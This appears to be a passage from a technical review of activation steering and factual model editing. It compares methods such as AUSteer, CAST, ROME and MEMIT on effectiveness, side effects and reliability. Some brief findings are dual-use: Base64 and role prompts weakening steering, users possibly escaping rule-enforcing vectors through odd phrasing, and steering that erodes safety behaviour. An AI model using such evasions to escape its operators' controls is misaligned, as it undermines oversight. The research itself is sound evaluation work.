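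This experiment is less persuasive than it looks. Coordinate 84 was chosen from 32 that were tried, and the best of 32 will look good partly by luck. In the only example shown, steering it made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely on a question whose answer was yes. If it does so on every question, the gain may come from correcting a bias toward answering no rather than from better reading.

Their full method, AUSteer, chooses coordinates by counting. It compares a good and a bad answer to the same question, notes which has the higher value at each coordinate, and repeats this over many pairs. A coordinate that is higher for the good answer in 90 of 100 pairs gets a score of 0.9, and so does one that is lower in 90. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, and counting avoids favouring the later layers for that reason. AUSteer then picks at most 100 coordinates and multiplies each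 one:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + γᵢxᵢ

The size of γᵢ is the score times an overall strength. Its sign is positive if good answers had higher values at that coordinate and negative if they had lower ones. This rule can push a value in the wrong direction. If good answers tend to have higher values at a coordinate but its current value is −3, a positive γᵢ makes it more negative.

On five tests of common sense and arithmetic, the better version of AUSteer averaged 61.3% on Llama 2 7B, compared with 59.5% for the best older method and 56.0% without steering. The corresponding scores were 84.0%, 82.1% and 78.2% on Gemma 2 9B, and 83.2%, 80.8% and 78.6% on Qwen3 8B. The choice of coordinates mattered most. With random ones, Gemma scored 79.1%, only 0.9 points more than without steering. Replacing the multiplication with a fixed shift lowered the score by 1.9 points.

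That last finding agrees with several results above in which the best push depended on the current activation. Another example came in autumn 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and greatly improved its mathematics. A widely read blog post presented this as a new way of programming neural networks. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit was equivalent to steering. Astra had detected that the small model kept repeating itself, and had built a direction for repetition from short synthetic texts with and without it. The edited weights push the activation along this direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the activation. Wang and colleagues improved the result further by training the part that sets the strength.

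Both cases show that a small, well-placed change can improve a model's accuracy, though neither tests precision in SteerEval's sense. Feng and colleagues count how many numbers they change, but changing even one can affect everything the later layers do. Higher accuracy on arithmetic also doesn't show whether the method could produce an exact phrase or a moderate amount of a trait.

### Single neurons

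Feng and colleagues' coordinates have no particular meaning, but MLP neurons might. Neurons are also a natural unit for steering because each one adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream at every token, multiplied by the neuron's current value. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) treats a neuron as a steering vector that the model itself switches on and off. If most neurons each represented one concept, an operator could pick from hundreds of thousands of ready-made vectors without collecting examples or training an SAE.

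The claim that they do rests largely on Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are ones Cammarata does not yet understand. He also went back to GPT-2 XL, an older model in which his 2023 project had made sense of only 1.7% of neurons. The Hindustan Times, in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and predict when they will be active.

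How impressive these figures are depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata counts offshoots as part of the same job, as with a neuron that first responded to "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself". He also says the percentage changes with the threshold for weak activity. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. According to the IBTimes UK article *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose.

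For steering, what a neuron responds to matters less than what it adds to the stream. In *Part 1* of their study, Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adds "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron didn't mention the name, so someone searching such descriptions for a way to make the model say "John" would have missed it. Misleading SAE labels caused a similar problem in the AxBench experiments. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) also reports that an SAE feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether the feature will work for steering.

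Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what they contribute as well as by what activates them, and steering open models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. This is the best evidence so far that operators can steer a model without that training. Neuron steering still faces the same competition from prompts as other forms of steering.

Controlling a behaviour also often takes more than one neuron. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects, and Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Nanda objects more broadly that neurons with clear individual meanings could do something quite different in combination, so a list of their meanings would not be enough to predict what a change will do.

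Even a single neuron can have effects that its label wouldn't suggest. For the online *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, and another 35,074 replies were off topic. Some of these results are compatible with each neuron carrying a single concept, since pushing hard on a neuron for pirates could well make a model introduce itself as a pirate. But for an operator who only wanted the model to mention pirates more often, that change of identity would be an unwanted side effect.

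## Stress tests: side effects and reliability on new inputs

Steering a model for one trait usually changes something else too, and the neurons that changed a model's identity are an extreme case. The size of the unintended change can depend on what the user asks. Prompting and fine-tuning also have side effects, so a fair comparison should measure each method's side effects at the same level of intended effect. In the broadest comparison so far, published in October 2026, no steering method produced a stronger effect than a prompt without causing more side effects.

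### Features that change more than their labels suggest

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure such effects. The researchers took 29 SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet, most with labels about bias, politics or neutrality, and added each feature's direction at strengths from −20 to 20. They then gave the model multiple-choice tests of knowledge and social bias.

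MMLU scores stayed fairly close to normal for all 29 features at steering strengths between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. With a feature for awareness of gender bias set to 5, the model completed a sentence about a nurse with "she" and added a comment on the history of the profession. At 12, it wrote about men in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

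Side effects also appeared inside the safe range. Raising an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as its label would suggest, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by about 22 points. A feature for immigrants taking jobs changed anti-immigration answers by only 4 points. The gender feature raised the score for gender bias by 10% and the score for age bias by 13%. A feature for considering multiple perspectives was more useful. At a strength of 5, it reduced age bias by 17% and overall bias by about 3%, and the model stayed about as accurate on the bias test.

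Prompts about one topic also changed answers about another. Durmus and colleagues wrote five prompts about abortion, from strongly in favour of abortion rights to strongly against, and the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51% across the prompts. This may be due more to the training text than to either method. If people who oppose abortion also tend to write against immigration, a model made to express one opinion will probably express the other.

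The study left open whether a vector made specifically for reducing bias would do better. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2026) computed eight such vectors, one for each kind of bias, and found that the vectors worked better than prompting in every comparison. The researchers tuned the vectors on the bias test that Anthropic had used, and scores on that test improved by 12.8% on average. On another test, StereoSet, the improvement was only 1%.

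### A change of tone that costs accuracy

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a ready-made tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a description such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates examples with and without the trait, finds SAE features that distinguish them and sets those features to new values. The researchers prompted or steered two Llama models towards 14 traits while the models answered 171 MMLU questions, writing out their reasoning first. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer showed the trait and how coherent it was, both on five-point scales.

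| Model | Method | Trait | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No control | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No control | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

The damage varied widely between traits. The 8B model still got 60.8% right when steered to be concise, but only 24.7% when steered to be educational, about what random guessing among four options would give. The trait ratings also clustered at 1 and 5, so an average of 3.3 mostly reflected a mixture of answers with the full trait and answers without it. This is a problem for using a feature to adjust a trait by degrees.

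Sprejer and colleagues attribute the damage to steering itself, because prompts asking for the same traits did no harm. But on the 70B model the prompts raised the average trait rating by only 0.02, so they had almost no effect that could have done harm. Auto Steer changed the answers more and damaged them more. The study tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, and a lower strength might have matched the prompts' small effect with little damage.

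### Whole curves of effect against damage

Testing each method at a single strength can't show whether one is worse than another or was just set too high. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing most steering methods at 14 strengths. Its benchmark, SteerScope, plots how strongly the concept appears at each strength against how much everything else gets worse. A method that does less damage than another at every level of effect is the better choice, but if their curves cross, the choice depends on the level the operator needs. Prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning have no strength setting in this test, so each is a single point on the plot.

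SteerScope uses 500 AxBench concepts and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its 23 methods include two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning, though Yang and colleagues could afford full fine-tuning for only 20 concepts. One of the 15 metrics is AxBench's concept rating from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects:

- the relevance and fluency of answers
- knowledge, mathematics, language understanding and truthfulness
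- obedience to precise instructions, such as a word limit
- two kinds of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

The other three cover performance in other languages and dependence on the training examples, including how many a method needs.

To get one number for side effects, Yang and colleagues express each loss as a fraction of its scale and take the average:

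side effects = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

If relevance falls from 1.80 to 1.36 on its two-point scale and nothing else changes, d₁ is 0.22 and the average is 0.02. A broad average can hide one serious failure, and an improvement on one metric can cancel out harm on another.

On both models, every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt also had more side effects on average. The prompt-imitating modules from the AxBench experiments, with one module in every layer, raised the concept rating by 1.20 on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. These modules score higher than prompting on AxBench's overall score, but they lose that advantage once SteerScope's wider range of side effects is included.

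To test whether the result depended on weighting all eleven metrics equally, Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. They checked how often some other method, at any strength, had both a stronger effect and fewer side effects than the prompt. When every set of weights was equally likely, this happened less than 0.2% of the time on either model. When the weights fell mostly on a few metrics, it happened 11% of the time on the 2B model and 8% on the 9B model. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities is therefore more likely to find a method that beats the prompt.

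Operators who want a stronger effect and accept the side effects can also get one by writing a blunter prompt. The second prompt in SteerScope was a fixed instruction to include the concept even if it made no sense. In a smaller English test with the 9B model, this prompt raised the concept rating by 1.45, slightly more than any steering method at its chosen strength, but lowered relevance by 0.51 points. The prompt-imitating modules raised the concept rating by 1.41 and lowered relevance by only 0.20. For very strong effects, good steering may therefore keep answers more relevant than a blunt instruction does, although the blunt instruction did not harm fluency.

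Methods that train a vector generally had better curves than methods that compute one without training. AUSteer, which changes only a few coordinates, had no measurable effect on the concepts.

Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. On the 2B model, Yang and colleagues reversed several vectors that had raised MMLU scores, and the gains disappeared or became losses. So these side effects depended on what the vectors added, not simply on the model being disturbed.

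### The same control in other languages

Yang and colleagues also tested prompts, vectors and adapters made with English examples on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for the 2B model. The first two columns show changes on two-point scales, and the last shows the gain in the overall AxBench score in the other languages divided by the gain in English.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance lost, English | Effect kept in other languages |
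|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Prompt-imitating modules | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

Despite the low figure for difference in means, the vector still worked in the other languages, where the concept rating also rose by 0.31. But the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare, including prompting and LoRA, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English.

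The gaps were smaller on the 9B model, where the modules kept 96% of their effect, prompting 95% and difference in means 88%. Prompting still reduced relevance in English less than the modules did, by 0.04 points compared with 0.20. The harm done by a vector made in one language may shrink as models improve, but two small models aren't enough to establish a trend.

Fine-tuning also had side effects in this test. On the 2B model, LoRA had a slightly larger effect than prompting but lost almost three times as much relevance. Full fine-tuning lost 0.68 points and kept 68% of its effect in other languages, though that percentage is rough because it comes from only 13 concepts. Other studies have found broader damage. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety can make a model less fair and less safe, and that training on human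 preferences can make it more sycophantic, more politically biased and less truthful. Fine-tuned models can also pick up unwanted traits that are not stated in their training examples.

### Adding a concept and removing one

SteerScope mainly tests whether a concept can be made to appear. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) also tested removal in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They used four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version. For addition, they tried to get 60 concepts, such as "carrot" and "red", into answers to requests like "Tell a story". For removal, they gave the models prompts designed to provoke toxic language. They compared simple prompts and a small LoRA adapter with three steering methods, including difference in means.

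On base models, steering could add a concept, but often by making the model repeat itself. One model steered towards carrots wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. On instruction-tuned models, steering hardly added the concept. Prompting and LoRA did better on both kinds of model. But all three steering methods removed more toxicity than prompting or LoRA did.

Trained vectors steered instruction-tuned Gemma models well in AxBench and SteerScope, so steering does not fail on all instruction-tuned models. None of the three methods here was trained to produce the desired answers, and all three learned from plain sentences about the concept instead of replies to requests. Their failure is therefore better evidence against vectors built this way than against steering in general.

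The toxicity result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that an instruction to avoid a concept worked better than a RePS vector, but the toxicity prompts were deliberately provocative, much like the attacks that caused instructions to fail in that study. Together, the results suggest that steering is most useful for suppression when the user is trying to provoke the unwanted output. Macocco and colleagues also compared steering with fairly weak baselines. Their LoRA adapters had rank 2 and trained for only 30 steps, and their prompting baseline used simple prompts from an earlier paper.

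Many steering papers report perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and treat a low value as a sign of good writing. Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and the fluency ratings of their judge, another language model. Endless repetition, for example, has low perplexity because it is easy to predict. The number of different words divided by the total number of words tracked the ratings much better, with a correlation of 0.81. Repetition lowers this ratio, so the carrot sentence has 6 different words out of 10, but 6 out of 20 when written twice. Unchanged perplexity alone therefore doesn't show that steering left the writing intact.

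They also rated 1,200 of the texts themselves without knowing which method had produced each one. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the judge was 0.78 for the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for relevance. The judge often gave higher relevance scores than they did to answers that merely defined a word in the request. SteerScope used a different judge, but the low agreement on relevance is a reason to treat small differences in relevance scores with caution.

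### One strength for every user

In these experiments, researchers choose a strength using requests much like those in the test. Someone running a product has to set it once and then accept whatever users type. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) imitates this by choosing one strength per method on separate examples and keeping it fixed. To pass, a method must reliably produce the desired behaviour on ordinary questions, leave scores on general tests mostly unchanged, and keep working when the prompt changes. These changes include adding a role, using a different template and encoding text in Base64, which represents it as letters, digits and a few symbols.

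For refusals, Ding and colleagues published full pass-or-fail results for two methods on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. One method is a form of difference in means, and the other takes its direction from a linear classifier. Neither passed the first test on any model. Difference in means passed the second test on all four models, and the classifier method passed it on none. Only difference in means on Gemma 7B passed the third test.

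Despite these verdicts, both methods had a real effect on Llama 2 7B, raising the average probability of the desired answer from 0.65 to 0.77. But the first test also sets minimum levels for the final score, the improvement and its stability, and a method fails if it misses any one of them.

Base64 encoding lowered scores the most. On questions about made-up facts, it cut the score for difference in means on Llama 2 7B from 0.78 to 0.49. Every steered score listed under Base64 lies between 0.46 and 0.51, about what a model would get by guessing between two options. These older models probably couldn't read the encoded questions, so a prompt would probably have failed too, though Ding and colleagues see the drop as a weakness of steering. Roles and new templates are a fairer test, and their effects were mixed. Adding a role lowered the classifier-based method's score from 0.83 to 0.68 on made-up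 facts in Llama 2 7B, but raised it from 0.75 to 0.88 on refusals in Llama 2 13B. The benchmark compares only steering methods, so it doesn't show whether prompting or fine-tuning would be steadier.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average can also hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of difference-in-means vectors on each question separately. Steering made the desired answer less likely on some questions, and on almost half of them in many of the datasets. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried several ways of writing the training prompts. Every version had the intended effect on average, but the opposite effect on between 29% and 43% of test questions.

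For example, suppose that adding a trait changes the activations of three training texts by (4, 1), (4, −2) and (−2, 1). The average change is (2, 0), so the steering vector points to the right. That is roughly the correct direction for the first two texts, but the third text's activations have to move left to show the trait, and the vector pushes them right. The average doesn't show this disagreement, because three identical changes of (2, 0) would have produced the same vector.

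Braun and colleagues measured how closely the activation changes from different training examples pointed in the same direction. When the changes were more closely aligned, the steering vector had a larger effect and fewer test questions moved the wrong way. Disagreement among the examples is therefore a useful warning, and an operator can check for it before steering, because the check needs only the activations used to build the vector.

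Part of the problem comes from multiple-choice tests. Tan and colleagues split their training examples evenly between answer A and answer B, and between yes and no, but the vectors still pushed some models towards a particular letter or word. When that letter or word is the wrong answer, steering appears to backfire. This bias explained much of the variation between questions, so the share of failures could be quite different in free writing.

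Some behaviours are also harder to steer than others. Tan and colleagues tested two models and found that behaviours that were easy to steer in one were usually easy to steer in the other, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. This suggests that the behaviour and its examples matter more than the model. Vectors carried over best to new prompts when the model already tended to show the behaviour. Steering may therefore be least dependable for behaviours the model rarely shows, and those may be the ones an operator most needs to steer.

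*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) classifies individual steering failures by the model's activations. In the most common type, which made up 30–90% of failures depending on the kind of concept, the prompt's activation already pointed away from the steering direction before steering. The paper attributes this to the model not representing the concept for that prompt. Another 10–27% of failures occurred where small changes to the activation had large and erratic effects on later layers. Stronger steering is unlikely to help in these cases.

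### Side effects on manners and politics

Siu and colleagues looked for side effects in behaviours that ordinary ability tests miss. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to make up fewer facts, show less bias or stop refusing requests, using five methods. They then tested each steered model on 18 datasets, covering matters such as flattery, moral judgement and political opinion. They measured side effects with a root mean square:

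side effects = √((Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ²) / n)

Each Δ is the change in a score that the steering was not supposed to affect. Changes of 0, 0 and 30 points give about 17, compared with a plain average of 10, so one large change counts for more than it would in SteerScope. Increases and decreases count equally.

Reasoning hardly changed, with side effects averaging below 2 points. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to keep them talking, changed most, along with moral and political judgements. Political effects were the least predictable. Steering Gemma 2 2B to stop contradicting a supplied text made it agree more with left-leaning opinions, while steering Llama 3.1 8B with the same aim moved it to the right. Across the experiments on made-up facts, political shifts ranged from 28% to the left to 25% to the right. An operator who checked only MMLU would have missed these shifts,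 and tests on a different model might have suggested the opposite direction.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) and *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) both report that even steering towards harmless traits can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

### Steering only when a condition is met

One way to limit side effects is to steer less of the time. Stopping after the first few tokens of an answer is one version of this, which Zhu and Zhu tested. Another is to leave alone any request that doesn't need steering. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes the best-known method of this kind, CAST, which uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v changes the answer, and the condition vector c detects the situation in which it should change:

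h′ = h + αv if cos(h, c) > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

The cosine measures how closely two directions agree, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical, and θ is a threshold the operator chooses. Suppose c is (1, 0) and θ is 0.8. An activation of (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.95 with c, so the model gets the push, while an activation of (1, 3) has a cosine of 0.32, so the model gets no push. This check uses a vector to detect a concept, which vectors do well. In AxBench, a difference in means was far better at detecting concepts than at producing them.

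Siu and colleagues compared conditional steering with two alternatives. Their standard setup discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Removing this filter often made steering more effective, but frequently more than doubled the side effects. Replacing the filter with the condition usually kept the stronger effect with much smaller side effects. For made-up facts, conditional steering was typically the most effective of the three setups and added only minor side effects.

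Conditional steering did badly on bias because the questions in the bias tests looked too much like the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold. The condition was met too often, so the model was steered when it shouldn't have been. A condition also can't prevent side effects once steering is on. When Siu and colleagues conditionally steered Llama 3.1 8B to stop contradicting supplied texts, the model still became more biased and worse at moral judgements.

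Newer methods replace the on/off switch with finer control. *GAPS* (2026) decides separately for each coordinate of the activation whether to change it. It first selects the coordinates whose values differ clearly between the wanted and the unwanted concept. Then, as the model writes, *GAPS* changes a selected coordinate only if its current value looks more like the unwanted concept.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) weakens steering when the activation already fits the desired behaviour, and also when the prompt is unlike the examples used to compute the steering vector. To measure how unlike them a new prompt is, the method ranks it by how unusual it is compared with those examples. If steering starts to fade at the 90th percentile, a prompt at the 95th gets half the normal strength, and one more unusual than every example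 gets none.

Prompting can also be conditional, since an instruction can specify when it applies, and a separate classifier can determine whether to add it to the prompt. When steering switches off on an unfamiliar prompt, the unsteered answer does little harm if the vector only adjusts tone. But if the vector enforces a rule, a user might escape the rule by phrasing a request strangely.

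## Experiments on facts: editing located weights, retraining or supplying the fact in the prompt

Steering mostly adjusts how a model writes. An operator may instead want to change one fact the model has learned, for example after a company replaces its chief executive. This is the most specific form of control, because one answer has to change while all the others stay the same. Researchers have tried to do this by locating the weights involved in recalling a fact and editing them. Early results were impressive, but recent tests favour ordinary fine-tuning, done properly, or putting the fact in the prompt.

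### Tracing a fact through the network

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method called causal tracing to look for where a language model stores facts. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

The first run is normal, and the researchers record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the starting numbers for "Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes less likely. The third run keeps the noise but restores one activation from the first run, at one token and one layer. The effect of that activation is

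effect = P(Seattle, with noise and the restored activation) − P(Seattle, with noise)

If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" to 1% and restoring one activation raises it to 40%, the effect is 39 percentage points. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where the fact passes through the network.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to where the model uses it.

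### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) was built to test this idea. It treats an MLP's output matrix W as a lookup table. The input neuron values k are the key, which identifies the subject, and the output vector Wk is the value, which encodes the subject's properties. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs the key for the Space Needle and a new value to store under it.

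The key k\* is the average of the neuron values at the end of "Space Needle" over about 50 short random texts that end with the name. ROME finds the value v\* by gradient descent. It searches for an MLP output that makes "Paris" likely when the prompt asks for the city, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". So v\* is a learned intervention at a single token. ROME then changes the weights so that the matrix produces v\* by itself:

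W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that this layer receives on Wikipedia text. Without C, the formula has the same form as Dherin and colleagues' description of a prompt as a weight edit. Including C steers the edit away from directions that are common in the keys for other subjects.

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers, and the two numbers in a value stand for Seattle and Paris. The Space Needle's key is (2, 2), the layer now outputs (1, 0) for it, and v\* is (0, 1), so the output has to change by (−1, 1). Other keys tend to be twice as large in the first coordinate, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.5, 2), the divisor is 5, and ROME adds a matrix with the rows (−0.1, −0.4) and (0.1, 0.4). This changes the output for (2, 2) by exactly (−1, 1). The output for another landmark with the key (2, 0) also moves towards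 Paris, but only a fifth as far. Without C, it would have moved half as far. However, C increases the edit's effect on rarer kinds of subject, so the output for a key of (0, 2) moves four-fifths as far instead of half.

### The three usual tests

Meng and colleagues tested edits on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. The first test checks whether the edited model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The second repeats this with reworded prompts. The third checks that the old answer is still more probable for similar subjects that share it, such as other places in Seattle. The table gives the percentage of cases that passed each test in GPT-2 XL.

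| Method | Edit takes | Holds under paraphrase | Similar subjects stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with limits on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning either spilled over to similar subjects or failed to carry over to new wordings, and only ROME largely avoided both problems. But ROME's edits work in only one direction. After an edit changes the Space Needle's location, the model may still name it as Seattle's iconic landmark, and changing that takes a second edit. Volunteers rated ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than text from the limited fine-tuning, but less fluent.

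ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT, which changes a layer's matrix by

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts, R contains the gaps between the values those keys should produce and the values they produce now, and C₀ is a weighted summary of the old keys. ROME stores its one new fact exactly, while MEMIT balances errors on the new facts against changes to the old ones. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J).

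After 10,000 simultaneous edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time when the question was reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After fine-tuning, it gave the new answer 69.6% of the time, and 64.8% of the time when the question was reworded. After 10,000 ROME edits made one after another, those figures were 21.0% and 19.6%, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

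### Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

ROME and MEMIT seemed to show that knowing where a model stores its facts leads to better control. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact, edited it at several layers, and compared the strength of the trace at each layer with the success of the edit there.

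Edit success was almost unrelated to the tracing results. At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME in this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger trace (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

The first figure is hard to interpret because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little when Hase and colleagues measured success by paraphrases or by similar subjects. They found that across ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning, and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact. Since later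 layers receive the sum of earlier layers' outputs, an edit in one place can override information supplied in another.

Later work mostly supports this. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing located the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) edited a version of Gemma 3 that handles both images and text, and reports 95.2% success at the layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% at the last three layers. The traced layers did better on a finer test of generalization, with 75.0% against 70.9%. However, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that in models that process speech, layers and words with stronger traces gave better edits.

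Interpretability research gave these editing methods the idea of treating the MLP as a lookup table and making the edit at the last token of the subject's name. Hase and colleagues accept that ROME works better there than at other tokens. But interpretability hasn't reliably shown where a particular fact is stored, which was the more appealing promise. AxBench found a similar gap between detection and steering.

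### Scores when the model writes its own answer

The near-perfect scores also depended on lenient testing. Many studies used teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer before checking the next one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that starts with the wrong first name can still score on the surname. The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, so they didn't check what the model would have written next.

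In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed these aids. They used six editing methods to correct wrong answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, let the edited models write freely, and had another language model judge the new answers. Average success fell from about 96% to 39%.

That average makes ROME look slightly worse than it was, because it includes two methods that store edits in added memory modules and almost always failed. On Llama 3 8B, ROME fell from 98.7% to 69.1%, MEMIT from 96.7% to 64.9%, and a fine-tuning baseline from 100% to 56.0%. Much of the drop came from models that kept writing after they had given the answer. In a smaller controlled test, letting the model generate until it stopped on its own cut ROME's success from 78.3% to 55.6%. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then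 falsely added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

### Many edits in a row

Facts keep changing, so an operator will usually need to edit the same model repeatedly. Yang, Sun and colleagues found that after 1,000 single edits with ROME or MEMIT, none of the three models answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. With the fine-tuning baseline, the models answered between 23% and 53% correctly, but their answers to unrelated questions became much worse.

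Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, saw the same collapse with real updates. They built over 500,000 questions from changes made between February and July 2024 to Wikidata, a public database of facts. ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred updates.

One weakness is visible in ROME's formula. C describes keys from Wikipedia text, so it gives no special protection to the edits already made. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, propose another cause. Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others, and what matters may be

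relative change = shift along a direction / typical size of activations along it

A shift of 0.1 is a 1% change where activations are typically around 10, but a tenfold change where they are around 0.01. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest directions are millions of times stronger than the weakest, so even a small edit can swamp the weak ones, and repeated edits add up. Larger relative changes were associated with worse results for ROME, but there was no significant link for AlphaEdit, a newer editor that restricts its changes to directions that should not affect preserved facts. A large change would also do no harm in a direction that later layers ignore. Ren and colleagues present the theory as a hypothesis, and *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to distortion of the strongest directions in the weight matrices.

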